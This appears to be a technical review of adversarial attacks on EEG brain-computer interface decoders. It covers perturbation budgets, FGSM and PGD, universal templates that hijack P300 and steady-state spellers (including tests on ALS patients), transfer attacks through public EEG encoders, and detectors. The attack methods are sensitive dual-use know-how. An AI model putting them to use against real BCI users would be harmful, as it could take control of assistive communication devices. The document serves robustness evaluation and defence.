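A blink artefact often exceeds 100 µV at the front of the head, and tense jaw or neck muscles can add tens of microvolts, mostly at higher frequencies. These amplitudes do not justify a maximum-norm budget of 100 µV, which would let an attacker add that much at every electrode and in every sample. If the EEG has a standard deviation of 10 µV, such a perturbation could have 100 times its power. A perturbation as large as a blink is plausible only if it also has the shape and duration of a blink and is strongest near the eyes. A suitable budget would limit the number, timing and strength of realistic artefacts instead of the size of an arbitrary perturbation.

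Variation between trials is smaller than a blink but far larger than the usual budgets. If two trials from the same class have unrelated background activity, each with standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ. In standardised units that is about 1.4, or 14 times the largest change that Zhang and Wu allowed. A maximum-norm budget this large would be useless because it would let the attacker remove the evidence for the label. Suppose the average response to a target flash is 5 µV higher than the response to other flashes. An attacker who can change each amplitude by 2.5 µV can lower the first and raise the second until they are equal, and no decoder could then use that response to separate them. Testing with larger budgets would reveal little about the decoder, so the difference between classes sets an upper limit on useful budgets.

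Between recording sessions, electrodes move slightly, gel dries and contact with the skin changes, which alters the strength of each channel and the mixture of sources it picks up. Because these effects transform the existing signal, they justify a limit on how far an attacker may rescale or mix the channels. A tester could set this limit by comparing the relations between channels in two sessions from the same person.

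### What a norm leaves out

Yi and colleagues point out that perturbations from gradient-sign attacks look like square waves. FGSM produces a jump of 2ε whenever the gradient changes sign between consecutive samples. A 10 Hz square wave has 81% of its power at 10 Hz, 9% at 30 Hz and the remaining 10% at 50 Hz and above. A 1–40 Hz band-pass filter would remove that last 10% and smooth the edges, but most tests add the perturbation after filtering.

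A tester can filter the perturbed trial again to check whether the attack depends on frequencies that the recording pipeline blocks. An ideal filter has already removed everything outside its band from the clean trial, so the second pass changes only the perturbation. If the decoder then recovers, the attack depended on the blocked frequencies.

Frequency also matters inside the band, because EEG power falls as frequency rises, while random signs spread their power evenly. Suppose EEG power falls with the square of the frequency between 1 and 40 Hz, and a flat perturbation has an overall signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB. The local ratio is then 30 dB at 2 Hz but only 5 dB at 35 Hz. If the power falls in simple proportion to frequency, the two ratios are 27 and 15 dB. In both cases, the perturbation is stronger relative to the fast rhythms than the overall ratio suggests. A separate limit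 for each frequency band would prevent this.

The head imposes a spatial constraint as well. Its tissues conduct current sideways as well as outwards, so each source in the brain reaches many electrodes, and neighbouring electrodes record similar signals. The standard model is linear:

x = A·s

Here s contains the activity of the sources over time, and each column of A gives the strength with which one source reaches every electrode. A perturbation that imitates brain activity must have the same form, δ = A·q, for some set of source signals q. FGSM doesn't impose this constraint. It chooses the sign for each electrode separately, so the signals at two neighbouring electrodes can shift in opposite directions. Hardware faults can also break the spatial pattern. A loose electrode may disturb one channel but not its neighbours, so a single-channel perturbation could plausibly come from a bad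 contact, though not from brain activity.

These constraints may protect a decoder less than they seem to. A one-second trial with 32 channels and 256 samples per channel has 8,192 entries. A signal confined to a band 39 Hz wide has only about 2 × 39 = 78 free values per second in each channel, or 2,496 across all channels. If the gradient is spread evenly over all directions, restricting it to this band keeps √(2,496/8,192), or 55%, of its length, and to a first approximation a Euclidean attack of a given size keeps the same share of its effect. Also allowing only ten spatial patterns across the scalp reduces this to 31%, so the attacker needs a perturbation about three times as large as an unconstrained one to do the same damage. These limits would weaken attacks on EEGNet less, because the perturbations that Zhang and Wu computed on it already had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz.

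### Attacks that use the structure of EEG

*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) built the spatial constraint into the attack by modelling how a signal spreads over the scalp. The attack targeted EEGNet in a wearable BCI and succeeded more than 50% of the time. Yi and colleagues describe it as a version of PGD for motor imagery. Requiring a realistic spread across electrodes therefore does not make EEGNet safe. Measuring how much the constraint protects the network would require the success rate of an unconstrained attack with the same budget on the same network.

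*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) replaced the added pattern with a mixture of the existing channels. The attack multiplies every trial by the same C × C matrix W:

x̃ = W·x

The perturbation is (W − I)·x, where I is the identity matrix. It is a weighted sum of signals already in the recording, so in effect it satisfies the constraints on smoothness and frequency automatically. It contains no new frequencies, so if x has been filtered to 1–40 Hz, the perturbation is limited to the same band. It has square edges only if the EEG does.

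The spatial pattern is less certain to be natural, since W could mix electrodes from opposite sides of the head. A penalty on distortion keeps the filtered signal close to the original. Some choices of W match ordinary changes in a recording, such as a change of gain, a new reference, or gel that connects two neighbouring electrodes. With 22 channels, W has only 484 values, while a separate perturbation for each 1,000-sample trial has 22,000 values per trial. The learned filter still brought decoders close to chance, and the study used random filters as a control. Impossible waveforms are a less plausible explanation for this result than for the FGSM results.

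Yi and colleagues tried to make perturbations less conspicuous by alternating between two kinds of step. One changes the EEG samples directly, while the other uses a wavelet transform to split the trial into slow and fast components, changes those and transforms them back. The task was to identify a person from five seconds of EEG. On the EEGMMI dataset of 109 people, the method fooled EEGNet in 99.4% of cases, compared with 94.1% for PGD, and reduced the mean Euclidean distance from 381 to 209.

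The improvement is real on these measures, but the wavelet step is not a constraint. It does not exclude any frequency, and the method has no explicit budget, so the size of the perturbation depends on the step size and the number of steps. The formula for the wavelet step raises a further difficulty. Let W now stand for an orthogonal wavelet transform and g for the gradient with respect to the samples. The gradient with respect to the wavelet components is W·g, and an ordinary step of size α gives

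Wᵀ(W·x + α·W·g) = x + α·g

This is the same as the ordinary step in the time domain. In practice the two steps differ because Yi and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate according to its past gradients, and the transform changes the coordinates. They also chose the Haar wavelet, whose basic shape is an abrupt jump, so the method does not favour smooth waves.

Their comparison of the components fits this interpretation. With EEGNet on EEGMMI, time steps alone succeeded in 94.1% of cases, wavelet steps alone in 93.7% and the combination in 94.5%, a range of about four trials in 500. The wavelet steps changed the perturbation's shape more than its success rate, reducing the dynamic time warping distance, which allows for small shifts in timing, from about 35,100 to 28,000.

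Work on epilepsy has used frequency information more strictly. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked decoders that work on brain electrical activity maps, which show the strength of the delta, theta, alpha and beta rhythms across the head. They used recordings from 22 children, cut into five-second segments. The attack computes an FGSM perturbation on the maps, reads off the change at each electrode, adjusts the corresponding frequency components and converts the result back into an EEG. The conversion matters because a perturbed map may not correspond to any possible recording.

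On one convolutional network, a map budget of 0.5, or 1% of the largest map value, reduced accuracy from 92% to 12%. Gaussian noise reduced it only to 84%, although it distorted the maps more. The accuracy of a network that combined convolution with a recurrent layer fell less, from 94% to 58%. The same perturbed recordings had success rates of only 1 to 3% against decoders that take raw EEG, so an attack limited to rhythm strength hardly tested those decoders. When Yu and colleagues mixed in a perturbation computed on the raw-EEG decoders, the success rate on them rose to as much as 64% without distorting the EEG more.

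Sparse attacks limit where the perturbation occurs. *SAGA* (Feng, Wang and Ding, 2021) allowed changes in 5% of the channels and 5% of the time steps, or 0.25% of the entries in a trial. Its algorithm repeatedly ranks the channels and then the time steps, keeps the most useful of each, and updates the perturbation there. Across three datasets and two networks, accuracy fell by an average of 77 percentage points. Much of this effect comes from choosing where to perturb. On a face-perception dataset, SAGA reduced EEGNet's accuracy from 94.1% to 0%, while FGSM on randomly chosen channels and time steps reduced it to 70.6%.

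The chosen channels formed a cluster and the chosen times formed short, continuous periods. Both are more plausible than scattered points, although the algorithm did not require either. Feng and colleagues also measured how strong the perturbation had to be to reduce EEGNet's accuracy to zero, as a percentage of the largest amplitude in the clean trial:

| Channels and time steps changed | Perturbation needed |
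|---|---|
| 2% | 42% |
| 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

If the largest amplitude is 100 µV, the attacker can use either a 42 µV disturbance that looks like a brief electrode fault or a change of about 1 µV over a wider area, and neither is clearly more realistic.

The 77-point figure may come from a test set of only 34 trials, since every accuracy on the face dataset is a multiple of 1/34. The map of selected channels is labelled in femtotesla, a unit of magnetic field, which suggests that this example came from magnetic recordings instead of scalp EEG.

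Yu and colleagues also tested a sparse attack, which selected up to five combinations of electrode and one-second period to change. With changes confined to those places, the attack succeeded in 30% of cases at the largest budget. When they let any change above the limit spill over to other electrodes, success rose to 80%, the headline rate. However, the attack was then no longer confined to a few places, and distortion of the maps rose about fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.29.

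The 2026 studies *AERIAL* and *SW-ProxyCE* limit only the maximum norm of the perturbation, so their results do not show how a smooth or spatially realistic perturbation would affect newer decoders.

### Can anyone tell?

Claims that perturbations are invisible usually rest on a plot. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), which attacked BCI spellers, magnified a perturbation ten times to make it visible in a figure. Yu and colleagues judged their clean and perturbed traces indistinguishable by eye, but saw a difference when they enlarged them. Visibility depends on how the traces are displayed. At a common clinical setting of 7 µV per millimetre, a change of 1 µV moves the trace by 0.14 mm, roughly the thickness of the line. A higher gain or a different filter could make that change visible.

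Yi and colleagues used no human viewers in what they called a perception study. They computed Euclidean distance, dynamic time warping and cosine similarity, and treated these as measures of what a person would notice. None of the studies by Feng, Yi, Yu and their colleagues reports a test in which EEG readers judged traces without knowing which were perturbed, and neither does *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chen and Wu, 2022). Such a test would be fairly simple. Readers would see clean and perturbed traces in random order, at their usual gain and filter settings, and their hit and false-alarm rates would show whether they could tell them apart.

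Chen and Wu did measure detection by software. They attacked three networks on the ERN and motor imagery datasets from the 2019 test, using FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. CW looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label by minimising

‖δ‖₂ + c·h(x + δ)

The term h is positive only while the decoder is right, and c sets the balance between the two aims. All three attacks could change each standardised amplitude by at most 0.1, and all reduced accuracy to almost zero.

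The detectors examined the output of each network's last layer. The uncertainty detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and measured how much its output varied. The local dimension detector used distances to nearby trials to estimate how many dimensions the surrounding data fill. The class distance detector measured the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the normal spread of the data. Each detector's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random perturbed trial as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

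The table shows the results for EEGNet. The ratios follow from the norms Chen and Wu report, for trials of 56 × 260 and 22 × 256 entries with a standard deviation of 1.

| Dataset and attack | Euclidean norm | Ratio | Uncertainty | Local dimension | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERN, FGSM | 12.07 | 20 dB | 91.8% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| ERN, PGD | 11.87 | 20 dB | 94.0% | 96.9% | 94.4% |
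| ERN, CW | 1.16 | 40 dB | 70.4% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Motor imagery, FGSM | 7.50 | 20 dB | 67.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Motor imagery, PGD | 6.75 | 21 dB | 65.8% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Motor imagery, CW | 0.39 | 46 dB | 55.8% | 71.7% | 69.4% |

CW needed far smaller perturbations and was harder to detect. On ERN, its root-mean-square change averaged just under 1% of a standard deviation, or about 0.1 µV for an EEG with a standard deviation of 10 µV. This average may include trials that the network already got wrong, which need little or no change, but excluding them would raise it to at most about 0.15 µV. An attacker with full access to an undefended EEGNet can therefore defeat it with perturbations well within typical amplifier noise, the strictest of the reference scales.

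The detectors also depended on being trained on the right type of attack. On ERN, Chen and Wu's uncertainty detector scored 70.4%, 77.5% and 74.9% for the three networks when trained and tested on CW, but only 30.8%, 22.5% and 25.2% when trained on FGSM and tested on CW. The two scores for each network add up to almost exactly 100%, so uncertainty still separated attacked trials from clean ones, but the detector trained on FGSM swapped the labels. FGSM probably pushes trials deep into the wrong class, where the network is unusually certain, while CW stops just across the boundary, where the network is unusually uncertain.

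Transfer attacks were harder to detect. The local dimension detector scored between 57% and 87%, and the other two were often close to guessing. These tests included perturbed trials that had failed to fool the target, so the low scores partly reflect weaker attacks. AUC also does not measure how many false alarms a usable detector would raise. If a decoder classifies one trial per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would reject 36 clean trials an hour.

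The detectors look for unusual responses inside the network, which a natural artefact could also cause, so they don't measure whether a perturbation is physiologically plausible. A more direct test would examine the signal's spectrum. Chen and Wu filtered the ERN recordings to 1–40 Hz but sampled them at 200 Hz, so clean trials have almost no power between 40 and 100 Hz. Abrupt steps added after the filter would put power in that range, so a simple spectrum might reveal perturbations that are invisible on a plot of the signal. An attack with a frequency constraint would avoid this.

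### Worst case or realistic risk

Developers can't predict what an attacker will manage to do, which is one reason to limit perturbations only by a norm. A broad budget includes implausible perturbations as well as plausible ones, so if no perturbation within it can change a decoder's label, no plausible one within it can either. However, many of the failures found this way may never occur, and defending against them could reduce clean accuracy without any benefit.

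An attack that succeeds with a plausible perturbation is good evidence of a real weakness. It also proves that the decoder fails under the broader norm-only budget if the perturbation fits inside it. If such an attack fails, that is much weaker evidence of safety, because the plausibility constraint may have made a good perturbation harder to find. When only a norm limits the perturbation, proven resistance covers every plausible perturbation of that size, but a successful attack may depend on one that could not occur in a recording. Most published results are successful attacks under a norm alone, which are less informative about practical risk than proven resistance.

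Besides admitting impossible shapes, a small norm budget excludes large but ordinary disturbances, so its worst case is not the worst case in practice. A 100 µV blink is plausible but far outside a budget of 1 µV, and so is the 42 µV burst on a few channels that Feng and colleagues' results would allow. A decoder could pass every test at 0.1 standard deviations and still fail on a well-timed artefact.

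A realistic attack needs more than a plausibly shaped perturbation, because the attacker also has to compute the perturbation and deliver it in time. Wu and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most realistic and the most difficult. But shape is the part a tester can vary while keeping everything else the same. Running the same attack on one decoder twice, first with only a limit on the norm and then with added limits on frequency and spatial pattern, would show how much accuracy the added limits recover. If the two results are close, as the calculation for band-limited perturbations suggests they could be, the dispute over realism matters much less for that decoder.

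## What the attacker knows and when the perturbation is fixed

Most white-box tests of EEG decoders ignore the problem of delivering the perturbation in time. FGSM needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each sample in a trial, which depends on the decoder's response to the whole trial. In a one-second P300 trial, an attacker can compute the change to the first sample only after the last sample has arrived, about a second too late to add it to the live signal. Offline tests avoid this problem because the complete trial has already been recorded.

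*Tiny noise, big mistakes*, the 2020 study of BCI spellers, uses a voice command to illustrate the problem. By the time an attacker has recorded the command and computed a perturbation, the phone has already received the command.

A per-trial result such as Zhang and Wu's accuracy of 0.195 therefore assumes that the attacker can alter a stored trial before the decoder processes it. The result shows that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but not that an attacker could add it to a signal in real time.

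### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance and adds the same matrix v to every trial. For example, suppose a linear decoder computes a score w·x + b and outputs "target" when the score is positive. Adding v changes every score by the same amount, w·v. If that amount is large enough, the decoder outputs "target" for every trial.

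In the linear example, a per-trial attack can raise the scores of non-target trials and lower those of target trials, but a universal perturbation moves both in the same direction. So on a two-class task, it can normally do no more than make the decoder give every trial the same answer, which leaves balanced accuracy at 50%.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, computed universal perturbations for EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on the three datasets from the 2019 test. Their method, total loss minimisation, solves

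minimise over v: mean of [ℓ(x + v, y) + α·C(x, v)], subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

The mean is over the training trials. In an untargeted attack, ℓ is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to label y, so minimising it makes the decoder less confident in that label. In a targeted attack, ℓ is the negative log-probability of the attacker's chosen class. The optional penalty C, with weight α, can favour smaller or sparser perturbations. The perturbation budget ξ was 0.2 in standardised units, and the algorithm clipped every entry of v to the range −0.2 to +0.2 after each gradient step. Liu and colleagues, like Zhang and Wu, used the decoder's own predictions in place of the true labels.

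They compared this method with an older one from image research, based on the DeepFool algorithm. The older method goes through the trials one at a time and, whenever v fails to change a trial's label, adds to v the smallest extra change that should do so. The table gives within-subject balanced accuracies, where chance is 0.50 for P300 and ERN and 0.25 for motor imagery.

| Task and network | Clean | Random noise | DeepFool-based | Total loss minimisation |
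|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| ERN, EEGNet | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ERN, ShallowCNN | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Motor imagery, ShallowCNN | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Total loss minimisation brought every decoder in the table to chance or close to it. Its advantage over the older DeepFool-based method may be partly due to the settings, because it could run for up to 500 passes through the data and was set to change every label, while the DeepFool-based method stopped after ten passes or once it had changed 80% of the labels.

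Liu and colleagues also describe their perturbations as smaller, but this depends on the version. For EEGNet on P300, they report a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 21.2 dB, against 17.0 dB for the DeepFool-based method. They list the same 21.2 dB for a version with a penalty on perturbation size. They describe their main experiments as having no penalty, and without it the ratio is 14.9 dB. At that ratio, their perturbation is larger than the DeepFool-based one and close in size to a change of ±0.2 in every entry.

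The paper includes no per-trial attacks, so the nearest comparison is with the 2019 test, which used the same networks but smaller budgets and different data splits. On within-subject P300 trials, the per-trial attack reduced EEGNet's raw accuracy to 0.195 at a budget of 0.1, and the universal perturbation reduced it to 0.17 at 0.2. The balanced accuracies were 0.22 and 0.50, because the per-trial attack reversed most decisions, while the universal perturbation made the decoder output "target" for nearly every trial, which is correct for the one flash in six that is the target. On motor imagery, the per-trial attack reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 0.156 with a quarter of the universal perturbation's budget.

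Liu and colleagues also added perturbations computed on the neural networks to the inputs of a classical motor imagery decoder, CSP followed by logistic regression. At a budget of 0.2, its accuracy fell from 0.58 to between 0.26 and 0.30. Random noise at that budget reduced it to 0.27, so the computed perturbations did about as much damage as noise. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 0.57 with noise and 0.42 to 0.52 with the perturbations, which is much better evidence that the perturbations transferred.

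A more constrained version added the same waveform to every channel. It reduced EEGNet's balanced accuracy on within-subject P300 trials to 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the less constrained version, and did not change ShallowCNN's accuracy of 0.74 on motor imagery. Re-referencing to the average of all channels would remove this perturbation entirely.

On motor imagery trials from people outside EEGNet's training set, each of the four targeted universal perturbations made EEGNet assign at least 98% of trials to the target class.

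### Fixed templates for two spellers

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* tested fixed perturbations on classical decoders and on whole spelling decisions. In its P300 speller, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid flash in turn while the user looks at one character. The decoder classifies the response to each flash. After up to 15 rounds, the speller outputs the character where the best row and column cross.

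To build the template, the study found the direction that pushes the decoder towards "target" for each non-target trial in the training data. It scaled these directions to equal length, added them up, filtered the sum to 0.1–15 Hz and kept the first 350 ms. Adding the template after every flash of one row and one column makes the speller favour the character where they cross. The template does not depend on the test trial, so the attacker can compute it in advance, but they have to know when each flash occurs to apply it.

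The steady-state speller has 40 characters, which flicker at rates from 8 to 15.8 Hz. Its decoder compares 1.25 seconds of EEG with sine and cosine waves at each rate and its harmonics, and picks the rate with the highest correlation. For each user and each character, the study optimised one template on 40 trials and tested it on 200 others.

The study reports two scores under attack. The user score is the share of decisions that produce the user's intended character, and the attacker score is the share that produce the attacker's. Both are averages over all possible attacker characters. The table shows selected users, including two from a supplementary test on eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. For the P300 speller, the ratio covers only the periods that contain the template.

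| Speller and user | Clean score | Score with Gaussian noise | User score, attacked | Attacker score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, user A | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 21.0 dB |
| P300, user B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 25.6 dB |
| P300, ALS patient 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 22.9 dB |
| P300, ALS patient 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 23.1 dB |
| Steady-state, user 26 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 24.8 dB |
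| Steady-state, user 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 25.3 dB |
| Steady-state, user 25 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 26.7 dB |

The attacker's character is the one the user wanted in one case in 36, so a perfect attack on the P300 speller leaves a user score of 0.028. For the same reason, a template that has no effect on an accurate speller has an attacker score of about 0.028. Patient 8's attacker score of 0.03 therefore means that the attack had no effect.

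Reporting both the user and attacker scores shows whether an attack controls the output or only disrupts it, which accuracy alone does not reveal. ALS patient 3 and steady-state user 3 kept similar user scores, 0.53 and 0.44. Almost all of the steady-state user's wrong characters were the ones the attacker had chosen, but about 30% of the patient's decisions produced a character that neither the patient nor the attacker wanted.

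The ratio in decibels also depends on the period it covers. Over the whole recording, the ratios for users A and B were 25.9 and 30.5 dB, about 5 dB higher than in the table. A round of 12 flashes lasts 2.1 seconds and the two templates cover 0.7 seconds of it, so averaging over the full round divides the perturbation's power by three, which adds 4.8 dB to the ratio.

A fixed template's size doesn't change with the signal either. The templates for A and B had the same amplitude in standardised units, so the gap of more than 4 dB between their ratios suggests that A's test recordings were about 40% lower in amplitude than B's.

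The steady-state results show why the choice of control noise matters. The study tested the eight users with the best clean scores out of 35. Their average clean score was 0.87, and Gaussian noise lowered it to 0.86. A sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker rate, with a ratio of 25 dB, lowered it to 0.68, and the optimised templates lowered it to 0.22. The decoder detects periodic signals, so the sine wave is the stricter control. Compared with the sine wave, optimisation accounts for 46 of the 65 points lost.

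The attack on the P300 speller weakened rapidly when the template came late, while the attack on the steady-state speller was fairly robust to delay. That robustness is to be expected from a decoder that compares the EEG with both a sine and a cosine, because a delay changes the phase of a wave but not its frequency.

The supplement to *Tiny noise, big mistakes* also tested templates on other people and other decoders. P300 templates from one patient almost never worked on another, while steady-state templates usually did. For steady-state user 25, the templates had an attacker score of only 0.17 on the decoder they were computed for, but 0.90 on a second decoder, which applies the correlation method in several frequency bands. User 25's apparent resistance therefore came from the first decoder or from how the study optimised the templates for it.

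### Queries and substitutes

The attacker made each of these templates using a decoder whose gradients they could compute. Without those gradients, an attacker can either query the decoder or compute the perturbation on a different model.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the decoder returns. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can change one amplitude slightly and estimate a slope from the change in probability. A motor imagery trial of 22 channels by 1,000 samples has 22,000 slopes, so estimating the full gradient once this way takes more than 22,000 queries. If the decoder returns only labels, a slight change usually has no visible effect. Attackers therefore commonly start from a heavily perturbed trial that the decoder already gets wrong and move it towards the clean trial for as long as the label stays wrong. *SW-ProxyCE*, in its review of earlier work,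 describes QELDBA (Qian and colleagues, 2025) as a label-only attack on decoders that identify people from their EEG.

An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute model, as Zhang and Wu did in their black-box test. In each case, the result depends on how many queries the attacker may make and whether the decoder returns labels or probabilities. An attack that runs out of queries may fail even though a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, so reports of robustness to a query-based attack need to include the query limit.

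In a transfer test, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and does not need to query the target during this step. The result depends on the substitute, as the grey-box results of 2019 showed, so a report has to specify the substitute's architecture, its training data and their overlap with the target's training data.

### A public encoder and a private decoder

EEG foundation models make a new kind of transfer attack possible. Developers often publish the pre-trained encoder, and other groups adapt it privately to their own tasks. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu tested whether the public encoder is enough to attack the private decoders built from it.

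In this study, the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but can't see or query the adapted decoder. The attacker also has 20 labelled trials per class from the same task, called references, which the decoder's developer did not use for training. The study tests 36 combinations of three tasks (four-class motor imagery, three-class emotion recognition and two-class seizure detection), three encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod), two ways of adapting the encoders and two data splits. The attack takes one FGSM step with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 in standardised units.

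FGSM needs a loss, and the public encoder has no classes. Cong and colleagues therefore build a stand-in for the missing classifier. They pass the references through the encoder and average the outputs for each class, which gives one prototype per class. For a trial x, let s_c be the cosine similarity between its encoder output and the prototype of class c. The loss is then

L(x, y) = −log [ exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ]

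Increasing this loss moves the trial's encoder output away from the prototype of its own class and towards the others. If the private decoder still separates the classes in roughly the same way, the label it predicts for the trial should change too.

To correct for directions in which trials of the same class differ a lot, Cong and colleagues rescale each direction by its spread within the classes, a step known as whitening. Since 20 references per class give poor estimates of that spread, they first move each estimated variance 40% of the way towards the average.

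The baseline is a task-agnostic attack that shifts the encoder's output without using the classes. The table gives the mean drop in balanced accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | All 36 combinations | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-agnostic | 5.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| *SW-ProxyCE* | 22.9 | 31.8 | 14.0 |

An attacker with the public encoder has almost all of a linear-probe decoder. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder, so perturbations computed on the public version work less well against the fine-tuned one. A tester who used only the task-agnostic attack would have found both kinds of decoder fairly robust, with a difference of only two points between them.

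The fine-tuned decoders behind the average of 14.0 also varied widely. Of those built on LaBraM and tested within subjects, one for motor imagery fell from 49.8% to 4.6%, while one for seizure detection fell only from 64.0% to 60.6%. Outside the 36 combinations, Cong and colleagues tested MIRepNet, an encoder pre-trained specifically for motor imagery. Its fine-tuned decoder fell from 70.5% to 10.6% in the within-subject test. They suggest that specialised pre-training may preserve more of the structure the attack exploits.

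Attacks with the same knowledge and budget differed in strength depending on the method. On motor imagery from new people, training an ordinary classifier on the references and attacking through it lowered the six decoders' performance by an average of 8.7 points. The average drop was 13.7 points for the plain prototype loss, 13.6 for whitening without the adjustment, and 20.1 for the full method. The decoders were the same in each case, so the smaller drops reflect weaker attacks.

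#### Assumptions behind the 22.9 points

The test is digital and perturbs complete trials, so the timing problem applies as it did in 2019. Cong and colleagues did not test a universal version of the attack.

The attack also uses the true label of every trial it perturbs, because y appears in the loss. The effect is visible in seizure detection on new people, where the balanced accuracy of a linear probe on Neuro-GPT fell from 65.4% to 7.2%, far below the 34.6% that reversing every decision would have left. Zhang and Wu did without true labels, and a prototype attack could too, by using the nearest prototype as its guess. Accuracy would probably fall less, but the paper does not measure this.

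Finally, the references match the task unusually well. In the main tests they come from the same dataset as the attacked trials, and in the within-subject tests from the same people. Cong and colleagues tested the effect of this match by taking all their motor imagery references from one person in a different dataset, with different equipment and 74 trials per class. The mean loss on new people was then 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 for 20 references per class from the original dataset and 30.3 for 100. A close match therefore helps the attack but is not necessary for it. With a single reference per class, the loss ranged from 2.4 to 19.3 points, depending on the decoder.

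### What each figure bounds

For a given decoder, set of trials and budget, let A* be the accuracy that would remain if every trial received its most harmful permitted perturbation. White-box, universal and transferred perturbations are all permitted ones, so none of them can push accuracy below A*:

A* ≤ accuracy under a white-box attack

A* ≤ accuracy under the best possible universal perturbation ≤ accuracy under a computed one

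A* ≤ accuracy under a transfer attack

Accuracy under any given attack is thus an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Low accuracy proves that the decoder is weak within the attack's budget, but high accuracy could result from either a robust decoder or a poor attack.

A white-box attack usually gives the tightest upper bound on a decoder's worst-case accuracy because it uses the most information. If it found the most harmful perturbation for every trial, no attacker with less knowledge could do more damage within the same budget. Actual attacks can miss that perturbation, so even the accuracy measured under a white-box attack is not a guaranteed minimum.

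A universal perturbation puts an upper limit on the accuracy a decoder can guarantee when the attacker must choose one pattern before seeing any test trial. A successful universal attack is stronger evidence of a practical weakness than a successful per-trial attack, although the P300 templates still needed exact flash times. A per-trial attack may still succeed where a universal one fails.

Transfer figures are the least informative about the decoder alone, because they also depend on the substitute. Liu and colleagues tested ShallowCNN on within-subject motor imagery, where its clean accuracy was 0.74. A universal perturbation computed on EEGNet reduced accuracy to 0.64, one computed on DeepCNN reduced it to 0.35, and one computed on a separately trained ShallowCNN reduced it to 0.27. A tester who had tried only the EEGNet substitute would have reported a loss of 10 points for a decoder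 that loses 49 when the attacker has its gradients.

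## Whether the attack was strong enough

A weak attack makes a decoder look robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, although a single successful one is enough to refute it. They re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on giving attacks misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, using better attacks with the same perturbation budgets.

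A recent EEG result shows how misleading a weak attack can be. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) trained EEGNet on six-class motor imagery and tested it on people outside the training set. One version normalised each batch of test trials using that batch's mean and standard deviation. The table gives balanced accuracy (chance is 16.7%).

| Version of EEGNet | Clean | Two black-box attacks | Three white-box attacks |
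|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation | 35.5% | 26.2% | 10.3% |
| Normalisation by test batch | 42.3% | 40.9% | 12.9% |

The new normalisation cuts the loss under black-box attacks from 9.3 points to 1.4, but raises the loss under white-box attacks from 25 points to 29. Testing with black-box attacks alone would therefore make it look like an excellent defence. The black-box attacks did less damage even though their budgets went up to 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the white-box attacks. One possible reason is that the new normalisation makes a trial's output depend on the other trials in its batch. An attack that learns by comparing outputs between queries would get unreliable comparisons if the batch changed.

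### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box attack for this kind of test. FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the clean trial, which may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each one. Chen and colleagues give it in this form:

x₀ = x + ξ, with each entry of ξ drawn at random between −ε and +ε

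xᵢ₊₁ = Proj[xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵢ, y))]

The attack starts at a random point within the budget, because the gradient at the clean trial may be zero or point in an unhelpful direction. Each step moves every amplitude by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Proj, then moves any amplitude that is more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. Under a Euclidean budget, the step instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds ε.

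The step size multiplied by the number of steps limits how far the attack can move an amplitude. An amplitude that starts at one edge of the budget must move 2ε to reach the other. Chen and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/10, a total of 2ε. *AERIAL*, the study of compressed decoders, used 20 steps of ε/4, or 5ε. A large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack, since 40 steps of ε/100 would cover less than half the distance from the clean trial to the edge.

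Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and a trial counts as correct only if the decoder classifies it correctly after every run. Suppose each run has an independent 30% chance of finding a harmful perturbation for a difficult trial. One run misses it 70% of the time, two runs both miss it 49% of the time, and five runs all miss it 17% of the time.

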